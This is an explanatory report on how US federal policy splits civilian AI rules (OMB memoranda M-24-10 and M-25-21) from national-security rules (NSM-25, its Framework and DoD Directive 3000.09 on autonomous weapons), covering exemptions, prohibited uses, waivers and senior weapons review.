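# How US federal AI policy separated civilian rules from national-security rules

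## Where the line falls: the civilian rules and the systems they exempt

The United States government has two separate sets of rules for its own use of artificial intelligence. Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding rules for how agencies use AI, cover civilian uses such as scoring benefit claims or screening job applicants. Presidential memoranda on national security and directives of the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, cover military and intelligence uses. Neither set regulates AI companies directly, and the rules affect a company only when an agency buys or uses its products.

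Whether the civilian rules apply depends mainly on the computer system and only partly on the agency that runs it. OMB's rules do not cover an AI model used as a component of a national security system (NSS), a statutory category for federal information systems that serve intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or similar missions. A civilian department may operate such a system, and the Defense Department has office software that falls outside the category. Much of the argument about the separation is over how broadly an agency can interpret that category.

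### Who issues the rules, and whom they bind

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its authority comes from the president's powers under the Constitution and statutes. It binds the agencies it covers until a president revokes it. Citizens can rarely sue to enforce one, because presidents routinely end these orders by stating that they create no rights enforceable in court.

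OMB's director issues memoranda to the heads of agencies, and much of their legal force comes from laws passed by Congress. In *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on its draft AI rules, OMB cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act and older statutes on federal information technology as sources of its authority. One commenter had doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using a non-compliant system, and OMB answered that those laws supported such an order. Its AI memoranda bind only agencies and create no rights or duties for the public.

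A national security memorandum is also a presidential directive, but the president addresses it to named officials who deal with defense, intelligence and foreign affairs, and may keep part of it secret. Trump addressed his current directive on national-security AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to fifteen officials, including the Secretary of War and the director of the CIA. He also ordered a classified annex.

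### What counts as a national security system

Congress wrote the definition into section 3552(b)(6) of the U.S. Code's *Title 44*. It covers any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization uses or operates on its behalf, provided the system meets at least one of six tests:

1. Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
2. It involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security.
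3. It involves command and control of military forces.
4. It involves equipment integral to a weapon or weapons system.
5. It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
6. Procedures for classified information protect it at all times.

The mission-critical test excludes systems for routine administrative and business work, and the statute lists payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management as examples. This exclusion limits only the mission-critical test, though readers often take it as a general exemption for office software. A personnel database that involves intelligence activities can still be an NSS, and so can a payroll system that an agency protects with classification procedures at all times. Congress also left the word "involves" loose, setting no minimum share of a system's work that must concern intelligence before the whole system counts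 as an NSS.

### The separation before and under Biden

The split predates the Biden administration. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), which gave agencies nine principles for trustworthy AI and required them to publish yearly inventories of their non-classified, non-sensitive uses. The order exempted the entire Defense Department and every agency or component working wholly within the intelligence community (the agencies listed in 50 U.S.C. 3003, including the CIA, the NSA and parts of other departments). It also exempted AI used "in whole or in part" in defense or national security systems, and agencies could decide for themselves that a system belonged in that group. Trump's stated reason was that the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence had already adopted their own ethical principles that year.

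Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 kept the civilian and national-security rules separate and assigned them to different offices. Section 10 assigned the guidance on civilian use to OMB. In section 10.1(i), which OMB quoted in its reply to commenters, Biden directed that this guidance "shall not apply to AI when it is used as a component" of an NSS. Section 4.8, in the Federal Register (2023), gave White House staff 270 days to submit a separate memorandum covering AI in those systems "or for military and intelligence purposes". That last phrase made the memorandum's scope wider than the civilian exemption, so a military use of AI outside any NSS could come under both the memorandum and the civilian guidance. Biden signed the memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, nearly seven months after the civilian rules came out.

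### What M-24-10 required

OMB set out the civilian rules in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which director Shalanda Young issued on 28 March 2024. The strictest requirements applied to two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or entity, and that decision had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

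Whether a system is covered depends largely on the phrase "principal basis". A model whose score decides a benefit claim clearly meets the definition, but one that only sorts the papers a caseworker reads may not. To limit disputes, OMB listed fourteen purposes in each category that it presumed to qualify, including running electrical grids, steering vehicles, forecasting crime, assessing asylum seekers and setting employees' pay. An agency could rebut the presumption only through its Chief AI Officer, a post OMB told every agency to fill within 60 days. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

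OMB required agencies to follow "minimum practices" for AI in either category. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its purpose, expected benefit, risks and data, test it under conditions close to real use, and have someone outside the development team evaluate the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, OMB told agencies not to use the AI. While using a system, an agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, reduce new risks, train its operators, provide human oversight for consequential actions and explain the system publicly in plain language.

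Agencies had six more duties when they used rights-impacting AI. They had to look for disparities between demographic groups and mitigate discrimination, consult affected communities, and keep watching for discrimination after launch. They also had to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, offer them reconsideration by a human, and let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable.

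Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring their AI into compliance or stop using it. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice for a specific application after finding in writing that compliance would raise overall risk or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground can be read broadly. Several commenters on the draft had wanted waivers limited or abolished, but OMB kept them and required yearly certification and a public summary of each waiver with its justification.

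Agencies also had to inventory their AI uses every year and post a public version. Starting in 2024, they had to mark which uses affected rights or safety. The public inventories were outsiders' main source of information about the scheme.

### One full exemption and two partial ones

OMB exempted AI in a national security system (NSS) from M-24-10, whichever agency ran it. The Defense Department and the intelligence community received narrower exemptions for AI outside those systems. OMB's November 2023 draft had explicitly included the Defense Department's AI unless it formed part of an NSS, and the final text kept that rule. The department did not have to inventory each use, but it had to apply the minimum practices and publish aggregate figures on its covered uses and their compliance. Biden's civilian rules therefore covered more of the department's AI than Trump's 2020 order, which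 had excluded the department entirely.

M-24-10 exempted intelligence agencies from both the inventory and the minimum practices, even for ordinary office AI. Other parts of the memorandum, such as the duty to name a Chief AI Officer, had no such exemption. Its 2025 successor follows the same pattern.

| Where the AI runs | Minimum practices for risky uses | Individual entry in an inventory |
|---|---|---|
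| Civilian agency, outside an NSS | Required | Required |
| Department of Defense, outside an NSS | Required | Not required |
| Intelligence community, outside an NSS | Not required | Not required |
| Any agency, inside an NSS | Not required | Not required |

### Three systems on either side of the line

A Defense Department model that calculates pay for civilian staff is not an NSS unless the department protects it under classification procedures. The statute lists payroll as an example of the routine administration that the mission-critical test excludes, and a normal payroll system involves no intelligence work, codes, command or weapons. Pay decisions are on OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting uses, so M-24-10 required the department to assess and test the model and give staff a route to human review. The model would not have appeared in a public inventory, but it would have counted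 toward the department's aggregate figures.

A model that recommends targets to a military commander is almost certainly a national security system (NSS), so it falls under the national-security rules. It involves command and control of forces, and may also involve equipment integral to a weapon. OMB did list "applying kinetic force" among the uses presumed to affect safety, but that entry has no effect on a targeting model because the NSS exemption applies first.

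The line is hard to draw when a border agency uses a face-recognition tool to check travelers and an intelligence office uses the same tool to look for persons of interest. If the border agency runs its own copy on an unclassified border-control system, that copy is civilian AI. M-24-10 listed biometric decisions about border access as presumptively rights-impacting, so every minimum practice applied. If both offices query one shared system, that system arguably "involves intelligence activities". If it is a national security system (NSS), the tool inside it is exempt for every user, including the officer at the passport desk, even though the traveler's risk of a false match is the same.

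OMB applied its requirements to the AI functionality, and expressly not to the whole information system around it, but the exemption depends on what that surrounding system is. An agency's choice of architecture can therefore determine whether a safeguard applies, even if nobody considered the safeguards when making that choice.

### The dispute over breadth

Members of the public raised this problem in their comments on the draft. OMB received 208 written submissions between 2 November and 5 December 2023 and summarized the objections in its reply. Some commenters called the NSS definition too broad and feared that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national-security purpose, which would shield AI used in law enforcement and immigration from the rules. Some asked OMB to explicitly cover "dual-use systems", which serve both national-security and other purposes and have both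 civilian and intelligence users. Others wanted OMB to remove every exemption for the Defense Department and the intelligence community.

OMB changed nothing, mainly on the grounds that section 10.1(i) of EO 14110 required it to leave these systems out. It added that the Advancing American AI Act does not cover the intelligence community and does not require an inventory from the Defense Department. This is a sound account of the limits on OMB, but Biden chose the instruction in EO 14110 and could have drawn the line elsewhere. OMB did not offer a test for systems with mixed purposes or explain why a border tool should lose its impact assessment when an intelligence office starts to share it.

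The office also argued that agencies do not designate an NSS lightly. Federal law limits the grounds, and two presidential directives, National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, imposed strict cybersecurity controls on any system with that designation. This argument has some force, since an agency that relabeled a system to avoid paperwork would take on different and heavier requirements. But cybersecurity controls keep intruders out of a system and do not protect a person whom the system wrongly identifies.

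Trump rescinded both directives in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which sets new cybersecurity rules for these systems. He also ordered each agency to keep a yearly inventory of every NSS it owns or operates, and had the interagency Committee on National Security Systems form a working group to "deconflict" which civilian-agency systems belong in the category. The working group's task suggests that civilian agencies had not been sorting their systems consistently. The order may curb careless labeling, but the inventories go to the director of the NSA and need not be published, and they list systems rather than uses of AI.

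For cybersecurity, NSPM-12 defines an NSS to include two more groups of systems, which NSPM-11 places under the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence. OMB's AI rules still use the narrower definition in section 3552(b)(6), so a Defense Department system could count as an NSS for cybersecurity and remain subject to the civilian AI rules.

### The civilian rules since 2025

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later, he issued the better-known AI order, Executive Order 14179, in which he directed three White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

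M-24-10 stayed in force for about ten weeks after EO 14110 was revoked. On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo's tone is very different, with much about removing bureaucratic barriers, but it keeps much of M-24-10's framework. Agencies must still have a Chief AI Officer, publish an annual AI inventory, follow a set of minimum practices, and stop using risky AI that falls short of them.

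Vought's office merged the two risk categories into one. M-25-21 defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects certain interests, or affects them in a legal, material or binding way. These are civil rights and privacy, access to programs such as housing and employment, access to government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. The list omits the environment, which M-24-10 had named under safety. Fifteen kinds of use are now presumed high-impact, still including pay decisions. Biometric border access no longer has its own entry, but the entries on biometrics in law enforcement and on picking one face out of many in public places would probably cover the border tool described above.

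There are now seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Independent review is still required as part of the impact assessment. OMB dropped the separate duties to measure and mitigate disparities between demographic groups, to notify people harmed by a decision, and to offer an opt-out. The impact assessment and monitoring still cover unlawful discrimination. The Defense Department's aggregate reporting requirement also ended, so the department must still apply the practices to its office AI but no longer has to publish yearly figures.

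Agencies can now remove a use from the high-impact category more easily. An "appropriate agency official" can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision and its justification where law and policy allow. It no longer has to report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and it gives OMB the determination itself only on request. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The two grounds for a waiver have not changed.

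M-25-21 keeps the exemption for national security systems in nearly the same words as OMB's 2024 guidance. In 2024 OMB had cited an instruction in EO 14110 as requiring the exemption. That instruction lapsed when the order was revoked, but Trump's 2020 order still excludes these systems. OMB explained in a footnote that they "are governed through other policy", and pointed to Defense Department and intelligence guidelines and to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It did not mention NSM-25, which was in force at the time. The civilian and national-security rules may yet become more alike, because Trump's NSPM-11 orders a policy for AI in these systems that should match M-25-21 where appropriate.

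Agencies had 365 days to put the new practices in place, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the deadline as 3 April 2026. Inventories were due at OMB by 22 December 2025 and on agency websites by 28 January 2026. To reduce the work, OMB let agencies group their reporting of twenty common uses, such as drafting documents or summarizing meetings, unless a use was high-impact. An agency may withhold an entry where disclosure law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of law.

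These inventories are weak evidence of compliance. For each high-impact system in full deployment, an agency answers nine questions about risk management, seven of them multiple choice, such as whether it has tested the system and whether an appeal process exists. The answers are self-reported, and a "yes" shows little about how good the test was. Waivers are more informative because each one identifies a safeguard that an agency has decided to do without. OMB required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026 and exempted only the intelligence community. The Defense Department therefore had to disclose any practice it had waived for its high-impact AI, even though it files no inventory.

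## The 2024 memorandum and its rules for military and intelligence AI

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It set separate government-wide rules for AI in national security systems, which M-24-10 had exempted. Its three objectives were for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and help build a stable international system for governing the technology. Much of the text covered practical means, such as visas for foreign engineers, computing facilities and protection against espionage.

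The detailed rules on use came out the same day in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). A committee of the National Security Council could amend the Framework without a new presidential memorandum. In expert reactions published that month by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, called this a good tactic because the rules could change as the technology did.

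The White House intended every federal use of AI to fall under either M-24-10 or the Framework, but the two left a gap. M-24-10's minimum practices did not bind intelligence agencies, and the Framework covered only AI used as a component of an NSS. Read literally, neither set of practices applied to a hiring tool on an unclassified CIA system that was not an NSS. However, NSM-25's definition of covered agencies included the whole intelligence community, so the memorandum may have been intended to cover such tools.

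### Prohibited uses

The White House barred agencies from using AI with the "intent or purpose" to do any of nine things:

1. Profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free speech and assembly.
2. Unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer.
3. Unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion.
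4. Infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff.
5. Infer traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone.
6. Estimate casualties and collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight.
7. Make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country.
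8. Issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning the reader.
9. Remove the human from critical steps in a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

Most of these bans were narrower than they looked. Because the first included the word "solely," an agency with any second reason for watching a protester could still use AI to do it. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objected to the word in Just Security. Toomey wrote that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long evaded similar limits by citing some additional purpose, however vague. The bans on suppressing speech and on discrimination covered only conduct that was already unlawful.

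The entry on casualties allowed an agency to use AI to estimate whether civilians were present and how many a strike would kill, if the agency tested the system rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout its life. Trained personnel responsible for the estimates also had to oversee them with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The White House set no maximum error rate and did not say how much time a reviewer should have.

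The nuclear rule had no such conditions. A human had to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The rule therefore covered the information given to the president as well as the launch itself, although it did not prevent AI from helping to analyze warning data. In *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Liang (2024) described the rule as a restatement of the administration's existing position.

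### High-impact uses and uses affecting staff

Agencies could use high-impact AI, the category below prohibited uses, if they followed minimum practices. The Framework's definition covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human and civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition.

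The White House listed activities that it presumed to be high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. They included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and determining immigration status. The list also covered work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could accidentally turn into weapons, certain malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, and finished intelligence analysis produced by AI alone.

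Uses that OMB's M-24-10 presumed to affect rights or safety were also presumptively high-impact, but only if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration. So although OMB's list included "applying kinetic force," a model recommending foreign targets abroad was not presumptively high-impact on that basis. It would probably still meet the general definition, but the agency using it had to determine that itself. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the White House deferred to Directive 3000.09.

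For the border tool that an intelligence office shares, the Framework restored some of the safeguards that the NSS exemption had removed. Because the tool influences who may enter the country, the border agency would have had to assess and test it even if it was part of an NSS. Travelers would still have had no right to be told that AI had contributed to a refusal.

Federal staff had more protection than the public. A separate category covered AI whose output was a "significant basis", a lower threshold than "principal basis", for decisions with serious effects on service members, civilian employees or people with a job offer. These included decisions about hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and medical diagnosis. In addition to following the practices for high-impact AI, agencies had to consult the workforce, seek consent where appropriate, tell people when AI had informed an adverse decision,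 and offer human review where practicable. An analyst who lost a security clearance could therefore learn that AI had played a part, but a member of the public whom the same agency put on a watchlist had no right to be told.

### Minimum practices and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following the minimum practices. Before using a system, they had to complete an impact assessment, realistic testing and an independent evaluation. These steps were largely the same as M-24-10's, though the Framework required the independent evaluation only where practicable. The impact assessment had to cover likely failures and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Agencies also had to check every high-impact system for unlawful discrimination and, where applicable, for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. M-24-10 had limited this duty to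 rights-impacting AI.

Agencies also had to train and assess operators, guard against excessive trust in the output, assign clear human accountability, and give staff a channel for reporting unsafe or prohibited uses. They had to keep monitoring the system and review it at "appropriate intervals", whereas M-24-10 required a review at least once a year. The national-security rules had no equivalent of M-24-10's duties to explain a system to the public and let people opt out.

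A Chief AI Officer could waive any of the practices for a specific application, after consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer had to find in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this decision. A waiver lasted up to one year and could be renewed, but it could not lift a prohibition.

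The White House required the officer to tell agency leadership about any waiver immediately, and to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Civil liberties and privacy officers then had to describe every waiver in the reports they already made under a 2007 statute, as fully as they could while protecting intelligence sources. The public was entitled only to an annual count of waivers granted and still active.

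### Inventories and oversight

Each agency had to send the national security adviser an annual list of its high-impact AI uses, with their purposes, benefits and risks. It did not have to publish the list or include other uses. Department heads could add categories of prohibited or high-impact AI, but had to keep public lists of those additions, with classified annexes where necessary.

Chief AI Officers advised the agency's head, chaired or chose the chair of a governance board of senior officials, kept the inventory, assessed risks and oversaw compliance. They also had to promote AI and remove barriers to its use. The White House allowed them to carry out the independent evaluation of a system, so the same official might encourage a project, evaluate it and waive a safeguard for it.

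The main check on agencies' use of AI was a group of oversight officials for privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety, who reported directly to their agency's head or principal deputy. These officials had to report on their AI work at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as practicable. Their suggested tasks included investigating misuse and handling complaints. Agencies also had to update whistleblower protections so that staff could report AI that improperly harmed civil liberties, privacy or safety.

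M-24-10 also relied on Chief AI Officers, but it made more of their work public. For example, OMB told agencies to publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036.

| | M-24-10 | The Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Prohibited uses, high-impact AI and AI affecting federal personnel |
| Publication | Public inventory of individual uses; totals for the Defense Department | High-impact inventory sent to the national security adviser; public lists of added categories |
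| Waivers | Yearly certification; public summary of each waiver | One year, renewable; public count only |
| Who checked compliance | Chief AI Officer, with reports to OMB | Chief AI Officer and internal oversight officials, with reports to the agency's head and the national security adviser |

### The AI Safety Institute's role

NSM-25 also gave a national-security role to a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute became the government's main contact with AI companies for testing frontier models, which are general-purpose systems near the cutting edge. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), a senior official called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter".

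Biden gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The White House wanted to know whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The NSA would run classified tests of cyber risks, and the Energy Department would lead on nuclear and radiological ones. If a model posed a serious danger to the public, the institute would tell its developer and pass on recommended remedies. Companies took part voluntarily, and the memorandum gave the institute no power to block a release.

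NSM-25 expressly left evaluation of the government's own military and intelligence uses to the agency considering each use, not to the institute. Even if a model had done well in the institute's tests, the agency still had to assess it under the Framework before using it to, say, compile a watchlist.

### The case for separate rules, and the ACLU's objection

Secrecy is the simplest reason for separate rules. A public inventory of intelligence tools could show an adversary what an agency can detect. The White House wanted the rules to be as transparent as practicable while protecting classified information.

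Officials put more weight on speed. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told officers at the National Defense University that the country had to deploy AI faster than its rivals, who were unlikely to observe the same principles. He argued that safeguards would help because "uncertainty breeds caution", and compared them to the safety standards that let early trains run faster. On the White House call, an official said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the law and policy allow. This is a good argument for clear rules, but it does not explain why they should differ from OMB's. The Trump administration later rejected the argument's premise, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 described NSM-25 as a burden on AI adoption. Neither claim is easy to test without public figures on how quickly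 agencies adopted AI under the Framework.

The law of war and the chain of command are stronger reasons for military and civilian rules to differ in content. Notice, appeal and an opt-out make sense for someone claiming benefits, but not for an enemy combatant, whose treatment depends on international humanitarian law. The White House required agencies to follow that law when AI informed their use of force. It also wanted military AI to stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to respect the president's authority as commander in chief. Rules that let a budget office order a weapon out of service would fit badly with that authority. Trump also relied on the chain of command in NSPM-11, which made commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties "at every level of command".

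The ACLU accepted that some details would have to differ. It objected that agencies would "police themselves", according to ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise*. The Center for Democracy and Technology also thought the memorandum relied too much on self-policing, according to Miller (2024) in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*. In Just Security, Toomey pointed out that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. He also criticized the lack of notice and redress for people harmed by an AI system. Patel added that internal offices at Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop abuses such as racial profiling, and that outsiders could not tell which set of rules applied to a given program.

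Officials partly addressed these concerns on the White House call, saying that national security systems already had to pass accreditation, that a group of government lawyers was working through new legal problems, and that the Framework would change as agencies ran into difficulties. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in Just Security against restricting AI too much, arguing that competitors such as China would not respect American limits. He wanted continual review of the prohibited and high-impact categories so that they did not rule out useful applications.

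These replies do not address the ACLU's main point, because accreditation and legal review are also internal, and secrecy does not rule out an outside reviewer with a security clearance. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, similarly criticized NSM-25 in the same collection for requiring several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress. The Framework narrowed that gap a little by requiring civil liberties reports, which go to congressional committees by law, to describe waivers. But no one outside the executive branch had to approve a high-impact use or examine the testing behind it.

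### What agencies did before June 2026

The internal checks could work only if agencies carried them out, and little is public about whether they did. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) that implementation would be "absolutely critical" whoever won the election. Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. By then agencies should have named Chief AI Officers and set up governance boards, but most deadlines fell later, as the American Institute of Physics noted when the memorandum came out. The minimum practices and each department's own guidance were due in April 2025, and the first progress reports to the president were due in July.

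NSM-25 outlasted EO 14110 and stayed in force until Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026, so those duties formally applied for more than a year. There appears to be no public account of how many high-impact uses agencies listed, how many they tested or whether they stopped any. The yearly waiver counts, which would have given outsiders at least one figure to track, do not appear to be public either. Other Pentagon documents are a poor substitute. DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, for instance, supports the department's general instruction on cybersecurity risk, so it is not evidence that anyone carried out the Framework's assessments.

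## How the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons

The White House and OMB both left weapons that choose their own targets to Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy dating from November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the latest public version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), on 25 January 2023. Trump's rescission of NSM-25 did not cancel the directive, but in NSPM-11 he ordered the department to update it within 90 days.

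The directive allows the department to build and field autonomous weapons, but some of them need approval from a small group of senior officials, once before development and again before fielding. It does not require a human to approve every attack.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" once someone switches it on. An operator-supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it can fire without the operator's permission, but the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

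A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what it attacks. A specific target group must be a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or model of tank. A drone sent to destroy the six tanks on an operator's screen is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were sent to destroy any tank of that model in a valley.

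The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not contain that phrase. A human "in the loop" usually means a person who approves each attack, but the department defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without that approval.

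The standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who knows how a weapon behaves might meet this standard by deciding when and where to release it, without ever seeing the target it finds.

The department does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. That reasoning is sound, since a gun defending a ship from a missile has seconds to fire, while a drone circling a town may have an hour. But such a flexible standard makes it hard to show that a particular weapon falls short of it.

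Other requirements in the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch it on and off. The department must also test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department states that this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking.

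### The senior review

Three officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
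| Human judgment | The design allows for it in the planned use | Demonstrations show that the controls, tactics and training allow for it |
| Unintended attacks | The design limits attacks to the intended time and area and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safety and security features are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that the system can be reprogrammed quickly |
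| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for major programs, and for others after the preliminary design review that ends the early technology work. A laboratory can therefore build and try out a prototype before any senior official reviews it. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, so a service cannot avoid review by sending a prototype to a combat unit.

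Four groups of weapons are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment) as targets.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only materiel.
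4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The military service or other component that develops a weapon must submit it for review if review is required. If the weapon is exempt, the department's acquisition rules must require a written record of the decision to exempt it before development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a component asks. The directive does not require the department to publish these decisions.

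In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The service must still test the weapon and have lawyers assess it. The directive does not define urgent need and, unlike the 2024 Framework, sets no expiry date for a waiver.

### Three weapons put through the test

A pilot can pick out an enemy aircraft and fire a homing missile that steers itself the rest of the way. The department classes such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, so they need no senior review. The classification depends on tactics as well as hardware, because crews must fire in a way that maximizes the chance that only their chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

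A ship's defensive gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, can detect an incoming missile by radar and open fire without an order. That makes it an autonomous weapon, and an operator-supervised one if a sailor can stop it. It is exempt from senior review because it protects a crewed ship from a fast attack and shoots at equipment. The exemption covers only that kind of use, so the three officials would have to approve the gun if the Navy wanted it to pick out people on a shore and fire at them.

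The third weapon is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and dives onto a target. If an operator marks one truck and the drone follows it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the drone searches for anything that looks like a rocket launcher and attacks what it finds, it is autonomous, and no exemption applies. Giving the operator an abort button would not change this, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. The department could still field the drone after both approvals.

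The same drone may be able to work autonomously or semi-autonomously. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Under the directive, a weapon with both modes needs senior review even if its crews use only the semi-autonomous one. But this depends on which modes the department "intends", and a developer could describe a drone capable of working autonomously as semi-autonomous and rely on instructions to keep it in that mode. Without specific approval, commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

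Target groups can also change during an attack. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The operator selected those tanks, but the drones must then identify which tanks in the area belonged to the group. The directive does not settle whether the operator still counts as having selected the tanks they identify.

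### What changed in 2023, and how often the review has been used

The 2023 reissue kept the human-judgment standard and the two-stage review, but gave the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs the role that the Chairman had held in the 2012 version. The department also added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, set up the working group, and incorporated the five ethical principles it had adopted in 2020, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The reissue also removed a 2012 restriction that had kept the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal check within the senior review, though the services must still obtain a separate legal review.

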